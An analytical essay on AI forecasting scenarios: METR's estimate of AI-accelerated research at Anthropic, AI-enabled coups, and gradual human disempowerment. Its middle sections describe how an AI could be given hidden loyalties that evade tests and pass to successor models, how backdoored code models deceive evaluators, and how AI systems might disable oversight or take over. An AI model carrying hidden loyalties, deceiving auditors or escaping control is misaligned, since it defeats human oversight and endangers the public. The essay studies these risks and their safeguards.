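Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

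The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

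Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7, roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.8 × 0.9 is the 80% share of a 90% increase. This speedup applies to all progress, while the multiplier of 4 that OpenBrain reaches in March 2027 applies only to algorithms. The team converts OpenBrain's 4 into an overall speedup of roughly 2, and calculates that Anthropic was five months ahead of the story. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same arithmetic gives a speedup of about 1.3, and most of that lead probably disappears.

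Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance. The team couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. The team's simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

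The update relies heavily on evidence that its readers can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the public report leaves out the specific evidence for METR's conclusion that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Without that evidence, much of the case that AI is the cause is missing.

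Anthropic's reason may well be genuine. If the company has found methods that make research twice as fast, publishing them would help every competitor, and METR itself accepted in January 2025 that openness can conflict with security. But Anthropic's reason, like OpenBrain's, becomes a stronger case for hiding how the acceleration works as the acceleration becomes more dangerous.

The public had also received a less alarming version of the facts in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

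The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon meet the threshold, and on November 10 it told them that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

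In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its model hidden. At Anthropic, by contrast, outsiders knew that strong internal models existed but couldn't see how quickly those models were improving the next ones. The public learned even this much only because Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to say what was missing. OpenBrain gives outside evaluators no access until a week before it releases Agent-3-mini, and then they test only that model.

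Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed one unusually good model to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

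Both accounts may be right, since companies can differ in how they use AI and in what they measure. *AI 2027* follows one leading company and has its competitors follow the same path a few months later. If the acceleration is much stronger at Anthropic than at Google, a regulator can't judge what is happening inside one company by inspecting another.

### New rules, and whether the story had anything to do with them

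In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law also protects whistleblowers.

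The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Developers who sign it report to the EU's AI Office on how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But the report is due around the time the model goes on the European market, so a company could use a model internally for months before reporting on it, as OpenBrain does.

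Both came after *AI 2027*, but both have other likely explanations. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties before a developer used a powerful model for anything beyond training and testing it, even if the public never had access. The governor vetoed it. METR and Apollo had argued for rules on internal use in the form that people who draft laws usually read. Anthropic added a threshold for dramatic acceleration to its safety policy in October 2024, six months before the story appeared. METR had already described the risk it investigated, so it did not need the story to prompt it.

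The scenario's influence on forecasters is much better documented. FutureSearch reread it a year later, compared it with the news, and moved its forecast by a year. When METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues immediately expressed it as a number of months ahead of the scenario, and so did Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The scenario gave forecasters a shared timeline to measure against, which neither Good nor Apollo had provided.

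SB 53's default schedule sets three months between summaries, regardless of how fast research is moving. If lawmakers had borrowed from *AI 2027*, the rules would probably account for the changing speed of research, the scenario's most distinctive detail. Three months is reasonable while AI makes research twice as fast, because each summary then covers about six months of ordinary progress. At the speed OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, each would cover more than twelve years of algorithmic progress.

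## Seizure of power by a small group using AI

A company that keeps its strongest AI to itself also decides who inside the company can use it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few executives, officials or officers could use such AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Forethought, a research organization in Oxford that works on neglected problems in the transition to very advanced AI, published the report twelve days after *AI 2027* came out.

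### Coups without supporters

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coup leaders normally need some soldiers to take part and the rest to stand aside, and afterwards they need officials and workers to keep the country running. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government eventually handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread. Forethought argues that AI could remove this need for cooperation in three ways.

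The most visible risk is an AI workforce that is loyal to whoever leads the institution. Governments and armies may replace people with AI to save money or keep up with rivals. If the AI puts the leader's orders above the law, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, working for one person while appearing to serve the public. An executive could tell the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of AI. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until systems with the hidden loyalty reached the government and the army. Davidson said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that the AI of 2025 wasn't clever enough for this and that testers would probably notice.

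Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Suppose a company can run 100 million copies of an AI as capable as the best human experts. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of the computing power would have the equivalent of a million top experts working on a plan to take power.

| Route | Main safeguards Forethought proposes |
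| --- | --- |
| Workforce loyal to a leader | Train AI to follow the law, and divide command of military AI among several officials |
| Hidden loyalty | Have outsiders audit models and training data, log internal use, and buy military AI from several developers |
| Exclusive access | Share strong AI with more employees, auditors and branches of government, and use its hacking skills to secure important systems first |

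Auditors need a lot of access to a model to find a hidden loyalty in it. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. A real plotter could make the task harder by training the AI on the company's own tests. Davidson therefore wants companies to keep the people who train a model away from the code that tests it.

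Training AI to follow the law also leaves gaps. Davidson thinks current US law might allow military robots that simply obey the president, and might also allow someone to give a company's next model a secret loyalty. Forethought therefore proposes a separate rule that AI must refuse to help with secret loyalties.

Keeping military AI neutral is another possible safeguard, but it could backfire. *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. But Davidson told AXRP that if 10% of military systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing, the 10% would be enough to seize power. Neutrality is therefore safe only while human soldiers can still stop the systems loyal to the plotter.

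A powerful leader could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but expects that many people would seize power only if they happened to get an easy opportunity. Safeguards that a determined plotter could defeat might still stop those people.

### Dr. Reeves and Project Prometheus

Forethought's report includes at least eight short scenarios. The one that combines all three routes is set in 2030, when the US government brings its most advanced AI development into a single program, Project Prometheus, led by Dr. Nathan Reeves. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him, then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Security tests don't detect this loyalty because Prometheus is far ahead of anyone who could check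 its work, and the armed forces adopt the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders military robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The order of events is the most useful part of the story. Reeves first has openly obedient AI, then uses it to make secretly loyal AI. The best time to stop him is when he replaces his staff, well before the military buys anything, so a government that inspects only finished weapons would be too late. The same point appears in the analysis, so the story wasn't needed to reach it, but the story makes it easier to remember.

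Reeves's motive is also believable. He doesn't set out to become a dictator, and he thinks each step prevents something worse. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this gradual path is more plausible than someone planning a coup from the start. He compared it to Volkswagen, where many employees worked on software that cheated emissions tests.

The weakest part is the sentence in which the military is soon using drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves. Davidson, who co-wrote the scenario, explained on AXRP why this might be very hard. A real army would have hundreds of AI systems, built for different equipment and interacting in complicated ways. Contractors would review the designs, and the military would already be looking for Chinese sabotage. He doesn't know whether one AI could keep secret control of all of it. The scenario skips the step he considers a serious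 obstacle, so it is poor evidence that the plan would work.

Someone writing rules today would learn more from another scenario, in which a company is training an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical requests as well as illegal ones, but the managers argue successfully that this would hurt productivity. The AI will therefore comply if someone later asks it to give its successor a secret loyalty. Nobody in this scenario is planning a coup, but an ordinary product decision makes one possible.

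### How the authors came to the topic

Davidson's two main research subjects are AI-enabled coups and how quickly AI could go from human level to superintelligence. They are connected because the faster AI improves, the further ahead the leading project can get.

He told 80,000 Hours that the researcher Carl Shulman had been talking about AI power grabs for a few years, and that Finnveden deserved credit for anything sensible in the interview. He had also become more interested in the subject because he was more optimistic than many colleagues about aligning AI, and if AI does what people tell it to, it matters more who those people are. Neither explanation involves writing a scenario.

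Davidson called the problem "surprisingly neglected" and suggested some reasons. Most people who thought about superhuman AI expected it to be hard to control, and they thought a takeover by AI would be both more likely and worse than one by humans. Discussions of human power grabs also risked turning into accusations against particular people.

Going through a coup step by step produced a few new ideas during the AXRP interview. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a company planning a coup would need to get its AI into the military faster than its competitors, so worries about misaligned AI might hold it back. Davidson hadn't thought of this. Filan also suggested chips that check whether a company is running the model it claims to run. They combined this with Davidson's earlier suggestion that companies store copies of their models securely, so that auditors with better tools could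 examine them years later. Like scenario writers, they asked what each actor would have to do next, but they didn't need characters or dates.

### Warnings before 2025

Several people had described parts of the problem much earlier:

- **2008:** The economist Bryan Caplan argued that new technology could help a totalitarian government last, for instance by extending its leaders' lives.
- **2014:** The economics writer Noah Smith warned that autonomous weapons could end "people power", because rulers would no longer need people to fight for them.
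- **2014:** In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that even an AI built only to answer questions could give its operator overwhelming power, which the operator might use illegitimately.
- **2017:** Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the company's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship".
- **2018:** Allan Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance listed "robust totalitarianism" among the extreme risks. It explained that autonomous weapons and surveillance could shift power from the public to leaders and leave democracies open to capture.

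Caplan shares only the theme with Forethought, but Smith described the obedient army mechanism and Bostrom described the exclusive access mechanism. The idea most likely to be new is that hidden loyalties could pass from one generation of AI to the next. Anthropic had shown in 2024 that a model could write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert flaws when told it was 2024. Forethought considered how people who want power could use this kind of deception. But Shulman's earlier conversations make it hard to say when the idea first arose.

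Forethought therefore made the risk more specific by separating the routes to seizing power, identifying who would have to act at each step, and matching safeguards to them. Most of this came from ordinary analysis, and the scenarios mainly illustrate it. Some people at leading AI companies had clearly thought about the risk for years, so those neglecting it in 2025 were mainly researchers and governments.

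### Who controls the AI in *AI 2027*

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* has to address which people control the AI, a question that hardly matters in the darker ending because AI takes over. By November 2027, OpenBrain is close to having superhuman AI that follows orders, but the written rules are vague about whose orders it should follow. Some of the people in a position to seize control fantasize about ruling the world. Some hold back because they have scruples, and others because they fear that their allies or the AI will betray them. The safety team can also read the AI's reasoning, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide.

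Control passes to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules. Every member can read every other member's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest. This is a specific safeguard that a real company could copy, but it only protects the members from each other, not people outside the committee.

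During the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of whistleblowers. But the superhuman model released to the public in May has undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The vice president, who had been trailing badly in March, wins in November. The authors attribute the recovery to more openness and a peace treaty with China, without connecting it to the hidden instructions. They describe the election as mostly fair, but the instructions in this hopeful ending are a mild case of the hidden loyalty they warn about.

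According to an appendix, this arrangement can't last and the committee must eventually either give up its power or use it to end democracy, with both outcomes plausible. The main story continues to the settlement of space without showing which happens.

The appendix on power grabs is close to Forethought's analysis and refers readers to the report, so the two works aren't independent evidence that scenarios lead people to this risk. There is also no evidence that people first noticed the risk in games. The *AI 2027* website doesn't mention a power grab in any of the tabletop exercises behind the story.

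Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project published a separate story in which a chief executive quietly takes over the world. Neither ending of *AI 2027* includes this outcome, and finishing that scenario had apparently made it easier to see which important path was missing.

### Does the threat require AI that obeys?

Forethought argues that an AI-enabled coup could happen without a solution to the alignment problem, because the plotter only has to trust the AI. A leader who wrongly believes the AI is loyal could still use it to take power, and the AI might then remove the leader. If everyone knew that the AI was misaligned, few people would dare to use it this way.

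Filan suggested on AXRP that this might protect us from company executives. Executives who have just created an AI that deceives everyone else have good reason to wonder whether it is deceiving them too. Even a 5% chance of that might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders, and that if it was already willing to release the AI, a secret loyalty wouldn't add much to the risk. But he agreed that companies worried about misalignment would be more cautious.

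The two dangers can therefore overlap, but some of their causes differ. A person can become president and legally order the army to buy robots, which an AI can't do. But misaligned AI systems from different companies might work together. AI systems with hidden loyalties to different people are less likely to do so, because a secret plot at one company doesn't make a plot at another more likely.

Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can successfully hide goals of its own, because a plotter can have a million AI researchers teach a model to pass every test, while a model with its own agenda has to work out how by itself. Detecting either kind of deception requires similar research, but most researchers have studied deception that nobody intended. Davidson ranks AI takeover as the more important danger, but thinks an additional person would do more good working on coups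 because so few people do.

### How likely a coup is in an established democracy

The strongest reason to doubt this risk is that successful military coups have mostly happened in countries with weak democratic institutions. Forethought answers that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same, but that automation could remove this protection. That history is therefore reassuring only while armies depend on people, and the disagreement is largely about whether governments would let autonomous weapons replace soldiers without effective checks.

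Elected leaders can also remove the limits on their power gradually. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office. AI could help such a leader with strategy and replace officials who refuse to cooperate. Davidson considers China and Russia even more vulnerable, because their leaders have already removed many of the obstacles.

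Davidson wouldn't give 80,000 Hours a probability of such a seizure of power in the United States, but wasn't confident that it was below 1%. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put it a fair bit higher. The episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025) give an estimate of 10% over 30 years for AI-enabled coups, or about 0.35% a year. Members of the AI Futures Project guessed that a chief executive had a 2% to 20% chance of becoming dictator if AI itself didn't take over. These estimates cover different events and are mostly guesses, but even the lowest would justify some precautions.

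Davidson thinks the best reason for optimism is that many people hold power now, and almost all of them would lose it in a coup. They can insist on safeguards while AI companies and governments still need their cooperation. This works only if they act early, because AI systems could already have secret loyalties by the time the army starts using them.

### What companies and governments did next

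Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, contains the clearest version of Forethought's argument in a company's rules. Anthropic writes there that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Forethought had recommended this, although the argument is old enough that Anthropic could have found it elsewhere. The constitution covers only the company's mainstream models, while the danger is greatest with models that few people can use.

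Forethought had also hoped that contracts would restrain governments, because a government can't change a company's terms on its own. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. A government can avoid one company's terms by buying AI from another, so contracts restrain it only if the main developers all insist on similar limits.

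Two of the proposed safeguards came into conflict that April, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and let chosen organizations use it to repair their software first. This is close to Forethought's advice to use such abilities for defense before releasing them widely, but it also left one private company to decide who got early access.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040* would also work against this kind of concentration by spreading power across more companies and countries.

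Lawmakers have done less. The whistleblower protections and internal-use reports in California's SB 53 could help expose a plot. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer could therefore comply with the law without assessing the risk of a bloodless coup.

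## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. "Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and four others, describes how this might happen. In its scenario, companies, governments and ordinary people keep replacing human work with AI for sensible reasons, until people have little influence over the institutions they depend on. The scenario has no plotters or escaped AI, and the paper gives no dates.

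### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because they can't run without them, though laws and good intentions also help. Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices, so a government that neglects its citizens risks strikes and revolts. Culture also depends on people to create ideas and pass them on.

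AI could remove the need for people in the economy, the state and culture, and each loss of human influence makes the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and a state funded by taxes on those profits has less reason to resist. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, citizens will find it harder to agree on what to complain about.

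*Position*, the version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, warns that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this. It also makes the stronger claim that disempowerment could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and would have no way to ensure they got them. For that to happen, those who control the resources would also have to refuse to spare even a small share.

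### An example: from wages to political leverage

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. Over 15 years AI takes over most paid work. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | $500 billion | $200 billion |
| Profits | $250 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Tax on wages | $150 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax on profits | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 23% |
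| Revenue lost in a month-long general strike | $16.7 billion | $5 billion |

Before automation, a month-long general strike stops production, so the government loses that month's taxes on both wages and production. After automation, AI keeps production going during a strike, so the government loses only the tax on wages.

The government is now 30% richer and could easily support everyone who lost a job. Suppose these people ask it to raise the tax on profits to 30%. The AI companies threaten to move their data centers to a neighboring country, which would cost the treasury $200 billion, more than three times what it collects from all workers. The finance minister decides against the increase. Everyone can still vote, but the people who want the increase have lost their other ways of pressuring the minister.

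How much influence people would lose if their work were no longer needed depends on how well voting alone can protect it. Retired people do little paid work, yet they get a large share of public spending in most rich democracies, partly because so many of them vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a healthy democracy, although many other oil states neglect their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, most Norwegian adults have jobs, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. No country has yet had an economy that needs hardly anyone's work.

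### Three earlier stories

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe that begins because AI is better at pursuing goals people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, than goals they can't, such as preventing crime. A police force that relies on such AI might eventually hide its failures and suppress complaints, because that also improves the figures. Investors in increasingly profitable companies might try to use their money to change the world, while their advisers merely convince them that they are succeeding.

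For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Later, choosing the measures becomes too complicated, so they leave that to AI as well. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people can't agree on whether anything is wrong, because they really are getting richer for a time.

The first half of *What failure looks like* has no characters or dates, so it is barely a scenario. The second half describes AI systems that seek influence and ends in a sudden breakdown. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that none of the concerns were new.

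Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, told a more concrete story in March 2021. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and other industries trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.

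The story is most useful in explaining why nobody stops this. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors no paper trail. American antitrust law is mainly about harm to consumers, and consumers are getting wonderful products at very low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are a danger, people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

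Critch then retells the story with some steps changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries give in. The ending stays the same, and Critch concludes that the danger lies in competitive pressure, which doesn't depend on who takes which step.

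Writing several versions of a scenario is a good way to show readers which details matter. Someone who objects that banks would adapt can read the version in which they do. The versions are weaker as evidence, because the same person wrote them all and knew where each had to end.

The following month Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people manage AI more competently than he expected them to in reality. They can no longer understand what automated factories, investment funds and armies are doing, so they judge these systems by their results. When an AI financial adviser puts someone's money into a Ponzi scheme, its developers train it to avoid investments that later turn out to be frauds. People also audit the auditors and install more cameras.

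In this scenario, watchdogs warn of coming trouble, and at first their warnings lead to real changes. But people can also train an AI to find something frightening in any factory, and eventually they can't distinguish true warnings from false ones. One AI auditor finds no problem, while a more suspicious one always finds a problem that it can't explain in terms a person would understand. This is more specific than a general worry that AI will be hard to supervise, and it suggests that regulators should measure a warning system's accuracy while people can still investigate its claims themselves.

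### What the 2025 paper added

| Part of the argument | Christiano, 2019 (first half) | Critch, 2021 | Christiano, 2021 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who slows down falls behind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can no longer judge what is happening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies stop needing people | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| States need citizens less once their work loses value | No | No | No | Yes |
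| It can happen even if each AI serves its user | No | Disputed | No | Yes |

The stories contained most of the economic argument. Kulveit and colleagues added a common cause, that human participation is no longer needed, and traced it through the economy, culture and the state. They used analysis, with examples such as states that depend on oil revenue. One reader complained that the paper needed more concrete scenarios.

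Besides these stories, other writing had described the mechanism before 2025. Critch credits Scott Alexander with describing, in 2016, an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans, and notes that the fastest version of the production web resembles Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac". Noah Smith had warned about rulers who no longer need people to fight for them. In December 2024, a month before the paper, the blogger L Rudolf L argued that AI able to replace labor would give states less reason to care about their citizens. The paper's new contribution is its account of how the three systems weaken one another, though parts of that are also in Christiano's essay.

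There is little first-hand evidence that anyone noticed the problem by writing a story. Critch had already argued in an essay for research on interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and he wrote his stories because the essay had no concrete ones. Christiano's account is more favorable to the method. He called his 2021 story the latest in a long series of gradually improving ones, credited other people's criticism, and thought that writing more stories might change his views. But he didn't name any particular problem he found this way.

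The stories therefore described parts of a known problem in detail, such as the missing audit trail and the useless warnings, while the paper laid out the whole problem systematically.

### Why slow decline is hard to write

A scenario writer normally asks what each actor would do next. When human influence declines slowly, the answers are dull and reasonable. A hospital buys software to write its letters, and a ministry lets an AI draft a consultation. No single decision does much harm, so the writer and a critic checking the draft step by step may both find nothing to object to.

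The problem also has no natural ending. Christiano's second story and the faster version of Critch's production web both start with gradual loss of influence and end with something that looks like a takeover. In Christiano's, machines eventually disable the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. In Critch's, which takes months, armed drones visit heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, from November 2025, follows AI's share of the economy as it grows from 1% around 2028–2030 to 10% in 2030–2032, but the story branches in 2032, depending on how fast AI improves after it becomes a superhuman programmer.

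Writers could instead follow one institution, such as a town council, for twenty years and record how many of its decisions people could still reverse. Such a story might be tedious, which is probably one reason few people have written one.

### Later attempts

The most ambitious attempt is L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, published in February 2025. It is deliberately specific, down to the names of future AI models. In the scenario, researchers learn by 2027 how to train a model so that they can still change its goals later, which removes the usual cause of a takeover. In the early 2030s people still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments, but they delegate more each year. Most of them trust AI more than any other source, because it is almost always right and helpful in daily life.

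In Alexander's summary of the scenario, preserved on the page *L Rudolf L* of an online index to his blog, governments mandate jobs for humans instead of paying everyone a basic income, and mass unemployment never arrives. This usefully corrects the simplest version of the argument, in which people lose their jobs and then their influence. If a law keeps people employed in work nobody needs, they have an income but can't threaten much by going on strike. Employment could therefore stay high while people lost their leverage.

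Near the end of the scenario, a thousand people give instructions to a thousand AI systems, and all the systems obey. Some of the resulting activities gain power and others fade away. After many rounds, the future depends mostly on which activities spread fastest, and only a little on what people asked for. This explains how people could lose control even if every AI obeys, but it illustrates a general process without depicting a specific event. A reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were fully helpful. The scenario has no scene in which someone asks a helpful AI to prevent this outcome and the AI fails.

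In L Rudolf L's scenario, the Chinese Communist Party emerges from a power struggle and commits itself to the perpetual existence of at least one billion Han Chinese people. This led one reader to suggest adding a similar guarantee to the US Constitution, since it would be easier to get now than later. People can bargain for a guarantee only while others still need them, and the guarantee might not last after that. L Rudolf L expects political leaders' self-image to restrain them, and compares this to eighteenth-century Britain, where opposition to slavery grew partly because slavery offended Britons' view of themselves as a free people. But even if leaders do restrain themselves, people who depend on that restraint have already lost most of their influence.

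Shorter scenarios concentrate on culture. *A Medium Scenario* (2025) ends with material abundance and AI entertainment so addictive that people give up almost everything else. One reader thought people might instead have many more children, because they would finally have enough time and money. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary*, written for newcomers, opens with a scene set in 2040 in which the reader has plenty of money and charming AI companions but no power to change anything. The scene illustrates an argument that was already complete, so it can only amplify a known risk.

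### Would a helpful AI warn its user?

The most important objection is that people with loyal AI assistants would find out what was happening and stop it. Christiano raised this with Critch in 2021. He asked why an AI chief executive that served its shareholders wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. He also asked why, if food and oxygen were running out, such AI systems wouldn't work as hard to secure them as they do to build factories. He wanted to know what an AI chief executive decides as its company stops benefiting people.

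Critch described that decision in his answer but not in the published story. In the answer, the board has already told the AI to act faster than the board can follow, because competitors' boards have done the same. The AI obeys, and makes compromises the board would rather have avoided. Every board might prefer a slower pace, but they fail to agree on one. Christiano thought companies could keep serving people while losing very little competitiveness. Critch thought they would lose much more early on, when companies that care only about growth could quickly outgrow the rest.

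The same disagreement came up again in the 2025 discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned personal AI might not solve important collective action problems, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. The author wasn't certain, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter at once.

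The earlier example of the finance minister shows why a warning might not be enough. An honest AI adviser could tell the minister that every country in the region would be better off if they all taxed profits at 30%, but it would have to add that a country doing so alone would lose its data centers. Better advisers might also help the countries negotiate a treaty and catch any country that broke it. So the objection is strong when AI makes agreements easier to reach and enforce, but weaker when one country can ruin an agreement by refusing to join.

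### Would owners and voters keep control?

A company's profits belong to its shareholders, however few people it employs, so anyone who owned enough shares could live well without wages and vote at shareholder meetings. This would mostly protect the rich, because many people own few shares or none. Ownership also gives less control than it seems to. Another reader of Critch's story pointed out that a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live.

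Governments have armies and police, and may not give up control easily. L Rudolf L thinks politicians are good at recognizing serious threats to their own power, and expects the US government to remain more powerful than the AI companies. That is plausible, but a government can defend its power against companies without sharing it with citizens. Voters are safer if they use elections to protect the vote and spread ownership while governments still need their taxes and work.

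*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paper's argument assumes institutions serve people reasonably well today. If people are already bad at recognizing when institutions fail them, they may not notice further decline or manage to organize against it. That would make the danger worse, but it would also make the effect of AI harder to measure, because there would be no healthy baseline for comparison.

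*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that the gradual scenarios share the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption deserves more attention than it usually gets, because data centers need electricity, imported chips and public order, and people who are losing their incomes may block construction or vote for someone who will. A careful scenario would have to include such a backlash, which might stop the loss of influence or might just persuade companies to build elsewhere.

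### Research and money

Researchers took up the idea quickly. The paper appeared at ICML, and Kulveit, Duvenaud and others organized a workshop in Vancouver in July 2025 on whether a world with AGI has any good stable outcomes for people. Also in 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh published a related account of how smaller AI harms might accumulate into a catastrophe. A 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo extended the argument to short-sighted policymaking and set it around 2049.

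*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control in a catalog of catastrophic risks and draws it as a flowchart. Capable AI spreads, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The flowchart is easier to work with than the full argument but narrower, since it would leave out L Rudolf L's scenario, in which people have jobs and incomes and still lose their influence. According to the catalog, much of the remedy comes after AI is developed, in how society adopts it and meets people's needs, so AI companies can't solve the problem just by building better-behaved models.

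The paper is harder to connect to any funding. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, offered up to $4 million for projects against AI-driven concentration of power, but that is a related but different problem, and the offer came before the paper. Much of the work that Kulveit and colleagues recommend is also unlike ordinary AI safety research, because it involves measuring how much economies, cultures and states still depend on people. Some of it would be cheap. Finance ministries already know what share of their revenue comes from taxes on wages, and could publish how that share changes as companies adopt AI.

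## Comparing several futures: the evidence from corporate scenario planning

Most AI scenarios follow one path, so they don't show how a plan would do if events went differently. Since the late 1960s, some companies have instead written several contrasting futures and tested the same plan in each. Researchers have run a few experiments on this kind of scenario planning, but they measured changes in people's confidence, biases and choices, and didn't count how many new problems people noticed.

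### Two uncertainties, four futures

In the most common method, called scenario axes, planners list the forces that could affect a decision and choose the two that are most important and hardest to predict. They combine two possible outcomes for each force to get four futures, write a story about each future, and test every plan in all four.

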